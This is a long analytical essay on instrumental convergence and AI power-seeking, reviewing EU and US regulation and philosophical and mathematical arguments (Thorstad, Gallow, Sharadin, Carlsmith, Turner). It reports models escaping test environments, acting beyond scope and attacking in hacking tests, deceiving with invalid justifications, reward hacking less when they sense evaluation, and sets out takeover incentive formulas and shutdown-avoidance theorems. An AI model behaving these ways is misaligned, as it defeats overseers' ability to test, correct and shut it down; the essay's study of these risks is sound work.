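The EU's AI Act is binding law. Developers can show that they comply with it by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) explains that, under the Act, officials presume a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer then has to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Osogami notes that the Act's definition of these risks doesn't expressly include human extinction, although a large enough failure could qualify.

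The code's safety and security chapter is more explicit. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks, including loss of control, which means that humans lose the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The drafters write that such a loss "may" come from sources including misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to goal modification and "power-seeking behaviour". This brings the vocabulary of instrumental convergence into European regulation, but power-seeking is only one of several possible sources listed.

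The chapter also requires signatories to examine a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, along with its capabilities, and the listed propensities include power-seeking. A propensity is harder to establish than an ability or a single act because it is a prediction about how the model will behave across many situations. The power-seeking propensity is the closest thing in any of these texts to the pursuit claim, but a signatory has to investigate it for one model at a time and may well find that the model has no such tendency. A legislator who thinks Thorstad is right about agents in general could therefore support the requirement without contradiction.

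The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against developers of these models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that don't sign the code, which Meta said in 2025 it would not sign, must still comply with the Act by other means.

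### Three bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into another company. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a model. Companies would also have to report incidents and build the technical means to obey such an order. The bill would apply to firms earning at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models developed with at least $100 million of computing. Penalties could reach $20 million a day.

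Its triggers mostly concern conduct. They include at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, loss-of-control scenarios, and efforts by an AI to conceal its capabilities or evade shutdown orders. The word "efforts" suggests a purpose, and Lieu has said that powerful systems can "go rogue" and "even resist human intervention".

The duty to build an off switch doesn't depend on the claim that AI systems will seek power. Factories put emergency stops on circular saws even though saws have no goals. Instrumental convergence matters for how good the switch has to be. Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to stop people from reaching its off switch, so if models tend to behave like that robot, engineers will need a switch that the model can't disable or persuade people not to use. A legislator who doubts the theory can still vote to require the switch and leave engineers to decide how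 much to spend on protecting it.

US Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on the day Newsom signed California's law, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing program. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. Nobody could release an advanced system without complying, and violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

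The definition of "scheming behavior" in Hawley's bill covers attempts by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators. Testers would look for scheming, self-replication and potential use as a weapon, and would help Congress work out whether AI systems could exceed human control. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would propose ways to prevent or manage it, including possible nationalization. So Hawley takes the catastrophic possibilities seriously, but the bill's stated purpose is to base regulation on "empirical testing". Developers would have to take part before anyone had observed their systems doing anything wrong.

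Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, is the most direct about AI's motives. His *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* focuses on the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives, rather than on how people might use it as a tool. Sherman compares humanity's position to that of the Neanderthals when our ancestors arrived. He consulted Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, while developing the bill.

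His worry only partly matches instrumental convergence. Self-preservation, one of the tendencies he wants researchers to monitor and prevent, is on both Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists, but self-awareness and ambition are not. Omohundro argued that a machine needs neither to resist being shut down. The chess robot never sets its own goal, and it resists the off switch to pursue the one its makers gave it. Researchers looking mainly for signs of consciousness could miss this resistance.

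The bill would fund research grants and a program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways to monitor AI systems for these tendencies and prevent them, but it would put no duty on AI companies. Sherman speaks of spending "a few million". This approach is sensible because, if nobody yet knows whether AI systems will seek power, research on the question is much easier to justify than a ban.

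### A model that takes a password

Suppose a large developer is testing an unreleased model internally, on a simulated network, and tells it to repair a broken database. The model finds an engineer's password in a file it was not told to open, uses it to log in and repairs the database. Nobody is hurt. Some real incidents have been much more serious. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that its Mythos 5 model took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs of a government hacking test, and that these actions affected real people and organizations.

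In California, the developer probably wouldn't have to file an incident report. Without serious harm, the case could only be reportable as deception of the developer, and whether it fits that category depends on details. The model's use of the engineer's login might count as a deceptive technique, and the argument would be much stronger if the model then deleted the record of it. The attorney general would still have to show that the episode revealed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The exception for tests wouldn't protect the developer, because it designed this test to find out whether the model could fix databases. The exception would apply if the developer had planted the password as bait.

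The company's framework must still cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use, and the company must send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, by default every three months. A safety employee with reasonable cause to think the episode revealed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk could report it to the attorney general, and the company couldn't lawfully punish the employee for doing so.

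From January, New York officials would go through much the same analysis on a shorter deadline. The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 could have covered more incidents. It counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if the behavior gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Opening the engineer's file fits that description fairly well.

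A signatory of the European code would have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but a borrowed password on a simulated network hardly counts as one. The company would still have to consider what the episode implied about the model's propensities. It would have to revise the report on the model that it files with the Commission's AI Office if the episode materially undermined its case that the model's risks were acceptable.

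Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security might call this a loss-of-control scenario and order the model suspended, though suspending a model over a repaired database would be strange. Hawley's bill would add no duty, since the developer would already be in the testing program and the Energy Secretary could request the relevant material. Sherman's bill would require nothing of the developer, but the researchers it funded would want to study the case.

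Nobody in any of these proceedings would have to prove why the model took the password, except for any immediate purpose a court might read into "to subvert" or "efforts". That helps, because the model's own account of its reasons may be worthless. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes replaying the government hacking test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

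The reason for the model's behavior affects what happens next. If the model misread its instructions, clearer instructions may be enough. If it uses any access that helps with a task, the company should expect the same behavior on every network it works on. But engineers can investigate the reason after the developer has filed its report, so the law can require the report before anyone knows the reason.

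### What a passed test proves

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect when it is being tested, is a bigger problem for these laws than the model's motives. If a model behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, a good test result is weak evidence of how it will behave in actual use.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, described the problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure doesn't measure how often the model concluded that it was in a test, or how often it acted differently as a result.

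*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) is an earlier example of how the institute tests alignment. The researchers had four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, work as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and looked for sabotage of safety research. They confirmed no sabotage, but found that models could distinguish the tests from real deployment. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' awareness of being tested rose from almost none to nearly the American level in a few months.

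A high figure is bad news only if the model suspects a test less often during real work. Imagine a model that never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 10 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96 percent of tests, evaluators will see misbehavior in 0.4 percent of them. If it is suspicious in only 20 percent of real tasks, users will see misbehavior in 8 percent, which is twenty times the measured rate. If it is equally suspicious in tests and real tasks, the measured rate will be accurate, and a model that always suspects it is being watched could be quite safe.

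Evaluators therefore need to know how much the suspicion changes behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) tested this on Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. The task offered an obvious opportunity for reward hacking, or scoring well by a route the designers did not intend, and Fable 5.2 took it in 34 percent of runs. After peralice added a line stating that the environment measured agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The rate for the previous model, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

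peralice did this in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. There is also an innocent way to read the result. A sentence about measuring behavior may work as a hint that the user cares how the job gets done, and a model that takes hints is doing what most people want. Even so, an inspector who had seen only the 7 percent would have badly underestimated how often the model cheats without the warning.

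OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The company monitors models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that look for misbehavior. Anthropic's published principles for Claude include behaving the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

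Anthropic has also looked inside its models for signs of suspicion that they were being tested. Its tools linked such suspicion to a concrete choice the model made in 43 percent of the transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, and in 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) credits the company for measuring this at all, but objects that it gives little or no estimate of which way the choices changed, or by how much. Without that estimate, an outsider can't tell how much to discount the safety results.

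Anthropic and AISI, which are best placed to judge these models, both found newer models better behaved than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. A regulator looking at the same improvement would face the same uncertainty.

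The damage a falsely reassuring test result does to a law depends on what passing allows the developer to do. SB 53 requires developers to assess, publish and report, but no model has to pass a test. Hawley's bill would punish developers for staying out of the testing program, but a developer whose model did terribly could still release it. Under either text, a falsely reassuring result would mislead officials but wouldn't give the developer any permission it otherwise lacked. The European code is more vulnerable to such results because signatories must decide that a model's risks are acceptable before they release it, and much of their evidence comes from evaluations. The drafters evidently anticipated this, since they tell evaluators to minimize the risk that a model deceives them, for example by deliberately doing badly.

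Motive does matter when an official decides how far to trust a clean result, because the official has to estimate how likely it is that the model behaved well only for the test. Those who accept the pursuit claim will think this fairly likely in a capable model, because hiding an unwanted goal until the test is over helps to achieve it. But there are more ordinary explanations for the same behavior. For example, training may simply have rewarded good conduct in situations that look like tests. An official can therefore discount a clean result without assuming that the model seeks power, just as a health department discounts a clean kitchen because it knows restaurants clean before inspections.

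An official can measure how differently a model behaves when it suspects a test and when it is doing ordinary work, and discount the test results accordingly, without knowing what causes the difference. This stops working once the model can also recognize the measurement. The official then has little except theory to go on, which is why Cohen and colleagues would not accept test results as grounds for licensing sufficiently capable long-term planners.

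When a model fails a test, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat the undesired behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model's reasoning shows that it thought the situation was simulated. That seems right, given how poor Mythos 5's reasons were for thinking it was in a simulation. California makes an exception for tests designed to bring out deception so that good testing doesn't generate excessive incident reports, but for the same reason a developer shouldn't dismiss what such a test finds.

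Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside testers need to see a model's internal workings, because a model may suspect it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. Without such access, governments may soon struggle to verify developers' claims about loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behavior of that model appeared only after Anthropic had begun using it internally under monitoring. The institute would rely less on tests before release and more on releasing models in stages, watching them in use and requiring authorization again at intervals. Real incidents have already changed Anthropic's risk assessment in a way its tests hadn't. In September 2026, the company raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment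 risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

Osogami would regulate how long an agent may act on its own. In the simplest version, if experience shows that every sequence of, say, 99 actions carries very low risk, agents may take 100 in a row before they have to stop. Osogami believes that seizing control is often the best strategy for an advanced agent, but an inspector could enforce the limit by counting actions, without deciding whether that is true. The proposal's weakness is its reliance on experience. Osogami also warns that an agent might behave harmlessly until a date fixed in advance, and until then such an agent would build up an excellent record at 99 actions and at 100.

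## Whether informal arguments establish the strong thesis

If a capable model can recognize any test that officials give it, they have to rely partly on theory to judge whether it would seek power. Most of the theory is informal, meaning that its proponents argue in prose from examples and don't offer a proof. Thorstad calls one of the most common versions the argument from misalignment, and finds it in the work of Carlsmith, Dung and others. It has two premises:

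1. People will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned AI agents.
2. Misaligned agents would probably pursue certain things, such as power, to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

If both are true, a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power to that degree, which is the strong thesis.

### How misaligned an agent would have to be

The argument works only if "misaligned" means the same thing in both premises. In a weak sense of the word, the first premise is almost certainly true. Thorstad imagines an AI that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea. It is misaligned, because nobody wanted it to have that goal, but it threatens no one.

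The second premise requires agents whose goals are much further from what people want. Thorstad describes two ways this could happen. An agent might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. Or it might care about that harm but value something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm. For example, a machine that considers human freedom very important and each new digit of pi only slightly important would still favor taking over if that let it calculate enough extra digits.

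Proponents offer two main explanations of how training could produce bad goals. One is reward misspecification, in which developers reward something they can measure, but it doesn't match what they want. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated agent for having few dry tomatoes in view. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. The other is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that works well in training but badly in new situations. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Developers may also fail to notice a bad goal, because the internal workings of these systems are hard to interpret.

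Thorstad accepts that all of this happens to some degree. He objects that many of the known examples come from very simple systems, and that none shows misalignment close to the degree the argument requires. For example, the agent with a bucket on its head hasn't shown that it would sacrifice humanity for tomatoes. He also expects these errors to become rarer and smaller as developers train more capable systems on a wider range of situations. But this is a forecast, and much of his support for it comes from a chatbot's answers.

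### What GPT-4o said about curing cancer

Stuart Russell, one of the computer scientists behind the proposal in *Science*, imagined telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. In his example, the system gives every living person several tumors within weeks, because this is the fastest way to run medical trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumors, and it refused, saying that its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering. When he suggested collecting keys and leaving the chests shut, GPT-4o pointed out that the game gave points for opening chests.

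These answers from GPT-4o count against an old picture of AI, in which programmers write a one-line goal and the machine pursues it without understanding anything else people care about. Language models learn a great deal about human morality and instructions from the text they train on. The answers would be quite reassuring if the main danger were that a machine would misunderstand a request.

But the argument from misalignment is about what an agent pursues, and an agent can know what people want without wanting it too. A badly misaligned agent that understood morality would probably have given Thorstad the same answer GPT-4o did, since, as he notes, announcing its plans would hardly help them. His question also made it fairly obvious which answer was acceptable. A model's answer to such a question is therefore very weak evidence about what it would do as an agent with a job to finish.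 In the replayed hacking test, for example, Mythos 5's attacks were often at odds with what it said when asked about them.

Thorstad has identified a real gap between the two premises. He concludes that the leading arguments "do not establish" the strong thesis. He doesn't show, or claim to show, that nobody could fill the gap.

### An agent with random desires

If almost any goal can go with high intelligence, we can't guess what a superintelligence will want. Bostrom thinks we can still guess many of the means it will use. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks whether we can make such predictions without knowing the agent's goals. He imagines a superintelligent, perfectly rational agent called Sia. For the sake of argument, he grants that Sia has desires and that, unless her makers design them carefully, we should treat them as a random draw from all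 possible desires.

Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it makes sense to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much of his time and he would probably fail. Some defenders of the thesis reply that a superintelligence could acquire wealth and technology with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the desires of Sia, his hypothetical superintelligence. Gallow's answer is only partial, because the chance of failure depends on ability as well as desires, and a much more capable agent would fail less often.

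The mathematics is fairly simple. Gallow represents Sia's desires as a function D that gives each possible world W a number, which is higher the better she likes that world. She rates an action by its expected utility, which is the sum, over all worlds, of D(W) multiplied by the probability that the action leads to W. Gallow then makes three assumptions about our uncertainty:

- We expect her to like every world equally well on average.
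- She is as likely to like a world more than that average as she is to like it less, by any given amount.
- Learning how much she likes one world tells us nothing about how much she likes another.

Under these assumptions, for any two actions, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. For example, if she had to choose between conquering the world and gardening, she would be equally likely to choose either.

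Biases appear when the agent has more options or makes several choices in a row. It is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. The rating of an action that might lead to many different worlds is an average over those worlds, so an action with a certain result more often comes out best (and also more often worst). In Gallow's example with three actions, the probabilities of choosing each are about 38, 33 and 29 percent, with the highest for the action that leaves least to chance.

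She also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between prizes A and B, or change them in a way that will make her choose A. Changing them leads to one possible outcome, while keeping them lets her choose the better of two others. If we have no other reason to expect her to favor any of the three outcomes, she will keep her desires two times in three. Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even this one in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

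Finally, Sia favors actions that leave her more choices later. If she can take one prize today or wait for any of four others, she will wait unless today's is her favorite of the five, so there is an 80 percent chance that she waits. Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that this needn't be a preference for power, or even for survival. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play and face a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so if Sia picks a whole strategy in advance and sticks to it, she will most likely play. It is also unclear whether getting rid of humans would give her more choices, since living among other agents tends to force decisions on her.

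Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but both answers are unlikely. He concludes that the thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is "mostly false", and that we need empirical work on what desires future AI systems will have.

Gallow's results are about an agent whose goals we know nothing about, and his third assumption makes it very rare for such an agent's desires to follow a pattern. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, will like a world with a thousand of them more than a world with a hundred, so learning how much it likes one world tells us a lot about how much it likes the other. An AI that developers have trained to make money or finish research projects will probably have patterned desires too, and resources help satisfy many desires of that kind.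 Bostrom's conclusion is more plausible for these agents, but only because we have assumed something about their goals. Thorstad also concludes from Gallow's work that an argument for dangerous power-seeking needs substantive assumptions about what AI systems are like and how people train them.

### A million dollars and a stick of gum

Bostrom's argument requires that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin begins by asking what it takes for an action to promote a goal. If it means making success more probable, the definition needs a baseline for comparison, and doing nothing can't always be that baseline. Suppose a job applicant will be hired if he leaves the committee alone and rejected if he does anything at all. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal,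 but it can't give him a better chance than doing nothing.

Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only compared with a particular alternative. An alarming conclusion may therefore be harmless once the alternative is specified. Whatever a man named Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. That gives us no reason to avoid Brett unless we expect him to face that choice.

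The same is true of resources. For almost any goal, acquiring an extreme amount works better than acquiring none, but an AI will rarely have only those two options. Sharadin rejects the alarming claim that an extreme amount works better than a moderate amount for almost any goal. A dollar is as good as a million for buying a stick of gum, and a million would get in his way if he wanted to belong to the middle class. He reaches a similar conclusion on a rival account, on which promoting a goal means making the world match it more closely, because a millionaire who gains another dollar is no closer to having gum.

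Bostrom mostly discusses open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, for which more resources are always useful. Sharadin grants that an agent with such a goal could be frightening if pursuing extreme resources did promote it. But nobody has shown that most superintelligent agents would have such goals, and having resources is different from pursuing them. Sharadin would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. Seizing an extreme amount of anything is harder than gathering a moderate amount, and failure can be much worse.

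Defenders of the thesis can reply to the gum example. Bostrom describes an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips but never becomes quite certain that it has counted correctly. Extreme resources might raise its confidence from 99.99 to 99.999 percent, which would, strictly speaking, promote its goal. But conquering the world for such a small gain makes sense only if the agent gives up and risks almost nothing by doing so.

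A better reply is that companies spend billions of dollars developing agents because they want AI that can run a business or a research program for months, not AI that can buy gum. Goals suited to long projects like these are more likely to be open-ended. Sharadin is right that Bostrom can't claim to know nothing about an AI's goals and also assume that they are open-ended. But a regulator doesn't have to claim ignorance, because it can look at what companies are trying to build.

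### How easy a takeover would have to be

In 2024, Carlsmith, who had set out the six premises three years earlier, published a framework for deciding when an AI would rationally try to take over the world. The AI must be able to make plans and stick to them, and takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough for a takeover to help bring them about, so an AI whose only goal is to fetch coffee within five minutes would gain nothing from a takeover that takes a month.

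The AI system's incentives must also favor trying to take over. According to Carlsmith, these depend on how good its best peaceful alternative is, how much it would value the world it took over, how likely it is to succeed, and how much it minds failing. They also depend on how strongly it objects to what a takeover would require, such as lying or killing.

The 93 percent threshold for the agent that plans 1,000 days ahead is one case of a general rule. Let B be the value to the AI of its best peaceful alternative, T the value of a successful takeover after subtracting for anything it minds doing, and F the value of a failed one. If F is the lowest of the three, an AI that maximizes expected value will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds (B − F) / (T − F).

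Suppose an AI wants only to keep one paperclip. It is 99.9 percent sure of keeping it if it cooperates, would be certain of keeping it after a successful takeover, and would lose it if the takeover failed. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99.9 percent. A second AI would get a thousand times as much of what it wants from ruling the world as from cooperating, and nothing from a failed takeover. It should attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 0.1 percent.

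Carlsmith's main point is that the classic argument for catastrophe mostly avoids such calculations by assuming that takeover would be very easy. The AI is assumed to be so capable that it would almost certainly succeed by any of a wide variety of routes. Its aversion to failure then hardly matters, and even a slight preference for ruling the world could be enough to motivate an attempt. Training it not to lie or kill may not help much, because it can find a route that the training doesn't rule out.

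If takeover is harder than that, each of these steps must be argued for separately. Fairly crude training against hacking and deception might stop an AI that could take over only by hacking data centers and deceiving people. The AI might also not want the world its takeover would leave, just as someone who would gladly accept a peaceful kingdom may not want one they could take only by destroying it with nuclear weapons.

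Some critics add that peaceful trade could be quite attractive to an AI. An AI that wants paperclips could sell its services and buy paperclips with the earnings, which avoids a war against humans and any other AI systems that object to its plans. The option to trade makes violence less likely, but AI systems that lawfully acquired nearly all the world's wealth might still leave humanity with little say in its future.

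Carlsmith has conceded to critics, including Thorstad, that the discussion of instrumental convergence was one of the weakest parts of his 2021 report. But he doesn't accept that the report ignored the costs and risks an AI would weigh. It discussed, for example, a contractor named Bob who wants money for himself. His employer pays him, keeps him out of the company's bank account, and can rely on the law if he steals. This arrangement works less well if Bob becomes an excellent hacker.

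Carlsmith now thinks there is no very clean argument for expecting AI systems that couldn't take over easily to seek power in harmful ways. There are instead several difficulties in controlling what these systems want, what they can do and what situations they meet, and these become more worrying as takeover becomes easier. He thinks something closer to the classic argument applies to systems that could take over very easily by many routes. This position is much narrower than a claim about intelligent agents in general. It also makes the danger depend on both what AI systems want and how well people defend their computers and institutions.

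### Whether the danger lies in the plans themselves

Some people who expect catastrophe argue that the danger comes from the task an AI is given, whatever the AI wants. They ask us to imagine all the plans that would achieve some enormous technical feat, such as building a working computer simulation of a human brain. If we picked one of these plans at random and carried it out, they say, it would very probably kill everyone, because most ways of doing something that hard involve seizing resources and removing obstacles.

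Alexander Turner, a computer scientist who wrote his doctoral thesis on the origins of instrumental convergence, disagrees. He accepts that the world determines which plans would work, and how much an agent reduces its chance of success by considering only safe ones. But the AI still has to choose a plan, and an AI with a strong aversion to lying will choose differently from one that hates people. Even picking at random is a way of choosing, and we would need a reason to think that AI systems do that. Turner calls whatever determines an AI's choices its psychology, including its goals, its habits and how it searches for plans. He argues that every prediction of convergence assumes something about psychology, not that advanced AI will be safe.

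One reply to Turner uses an analogy from physics. If you slide a door shut between two equal containers of gas, you won't trap more than 55 percent of the molecules on one side. The basic explanation is that very few arrangements are that uneven. In principle, a device could sort the molecules by opening and shutting the door quickly and precisely enough, but the explanation is still a good one for ordinary doors. Similarly, the large number of dangerous plans may explain why an ordinary attempt to build a superhuman planner would go wrong.

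Carlsmith mentions an opposing analogy, which he credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but this is no reason to expect a car to fail, because nobody builds cars by arranging parts at random. We don't know whether training an AI is more like shutting a door on a gas or building a car. The answer depends on how precisely developers can shape a system's goals, which we can't learn by counting plans. Carlsmith regards it as an open empirical question.

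### Why the thesis could still be true

The critics mostly avoid claiming that AI systems won't seek catastrophic amounts of power. Sharadin says we needn't be scared, "at least not because of arguments concerning instrumental convergence", and agrees that an agent with certain goals could be very dangerous. Gallow comes closest to calling the thesis false, but his argument concerns agents with random desires, and he allows that the biases he found may give us some reason to worry. Even if the critics are right that the arguments fail, the thesis could still be true.

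Legislators who hear that experts have debunked instrumental convergence should ask which claim the experts rejected. The critics have good reasons to reject the inference from "power would be useful" to "almost any intelligent agent would take over". They have much less to say against the narrower prediction that an AI would seek power if it had open-ended, long-term goals, weak scruples and an easy route to power. Carlsmith and others have made a reasonable case that such a system would be dangerous, but they haven't shown that anyone will build one. According to Thorstad, because informal arguments have persuaded so few doubters, a growing number of researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will seek power.

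## What the mathematical theorems about power-seeking prove

Most of the theorems build on a model from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). Alexander Turner, the lead researcher, tried to assume as little as possible in his early work. He now argues that every prediction of convergence assumes something about an AI system's psychology.

### Power as average attainable value

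The model is a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. The world is always in one of a finite number of states, like the positions in a board game. In each state the agent chooses an action, which takes it to another state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function R gives each state s a number R(s), which the agent receives whenever it is in that state. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its full amount. If γ is close to 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as rewards at the next step.

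A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. It is optimal if no other policy yields a larger discounted total reward, and V*(s) is the total that an optimal policy yields from state s.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power that a state gives an agent, they imagine drawing many reward functions at random, find the best attainable total from that state under each one, and take the average:

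POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The definition of power subtracts R(s), the reward in state s, because the agent is already in s and can't influence it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in permanent shutdown receives only the reward of one state, so its power is 1/2, the average value of such a number. An agent that can settle forever in either of two states will choose the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

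### What "most" means

These averages depend on which reward functions we consider likely. If the only possible reward function pays the agent for being in shutdown, then shutdown gives it the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore also prove results that don't depend on this choice. They take a reward function and list every permutation of it, meaning every way of reassigning the same numbers to the states. A comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, in every such list, at least as many permutations support it as oppose it. (An even split counts, so this is a little weaker than what people normally mean by "most".)

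Suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of four outcomes: shutdown, a workshop, a library or a garden. Each has a different reward, and there are 24 ways to assign the four rewards. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so an optimal agent avoids it in the other 18, or three-quarters of the cases. This doesn't require the agent to fear shutdown, and the agent avoids the garden just as often. Outside this simplified example, shutdown differs from the garden because an agent in the garden might still be able to leave.

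The first of the two main theorems compares states. If an agent has all the options in state A that it has in state B, apart from a change of labels, and perhaps more, then A gives it at least as much power as B for most reward functions. The second compares actions. Suppose one action leads to a region of states that contains a relabeled copy of the region another action leads to, and the agent can't enter either region any other way. Then the action leading to the larger region is optimal for most reward functions.

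The proofs work by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes the smaller region the better choice, exchanging the rewards of its states with those of their counterparts in the larger region makes the larger region the better choice. Each permutation of the rewards that favors the smaller region can therefore be paired with one that favors the larger region.

Few environments contain such exact copies. Turner and colleagues also prove, under less demanding conditions, that agents that maximize their average reward in the very long run tend not to end up in any one state that they can never leave. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into the nearest ghost reaches a single "game over" screen, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of other endings. Escaping is therefore the better choice under most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing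 to do with the game's usual score.

Seeking more power isn't always optimal in this model. In one example, the agent can reach three final destinations from one position and only two of them from another. The first position gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but going there is a detour unless the best destination is the one that can't be reached from the second. With random rewards, the agent does better by skipping the first position two times out of three.

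### Counting sheep in Dreamland

Thorstad has three objections to using these theorems to predict catastrophe. The first involves changing the environment. If shutdown in the example is replaced with nine outcomes that are equally harmless to people, such as nine ways of counting sheep inside a sealed computer, there are 12 outcomes in total. If they all have different rewards, a harmless one is best in 9 of every 12 permutations, so most reward functions favor leaving the world alone. Thorstad calls such a place Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in freely but can never leave.

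He argues that this leaves defenders with a dilemma. If most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there, engineers could remove the danger by telling them about it. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that the ways of counting sheep are much alike and value them about the same, then the number of outcomes doesn't matter, and we also can't conclude much from the fact that shutdown is only one outcome.

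The second possibility is more damaging. An agent that wants only paperclips gets nothing from any of the nine ways of counting sheep. If we treat them as a single outcome, the harmless choice is again best in 1 of 4 permutations. That share can be 25 percent or 75 percent in the same situation, depending on how finely we divide it into outcomes, and the right division depends on what the agent cares about. Defenders could reply that any real Dreamland would be a small part of the world and that the rest would always offer more outcomes. This reply makes the engineering fix less convincing, but it still relies on counting outcomes, regardless of which differences between them matter to the agent.

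### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad's second objection is that the theorems are mainly about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. These tendencies would make an AI system harder to stop if it were already trying to disempower humanity, but they don't show that it would try. On this point, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else.

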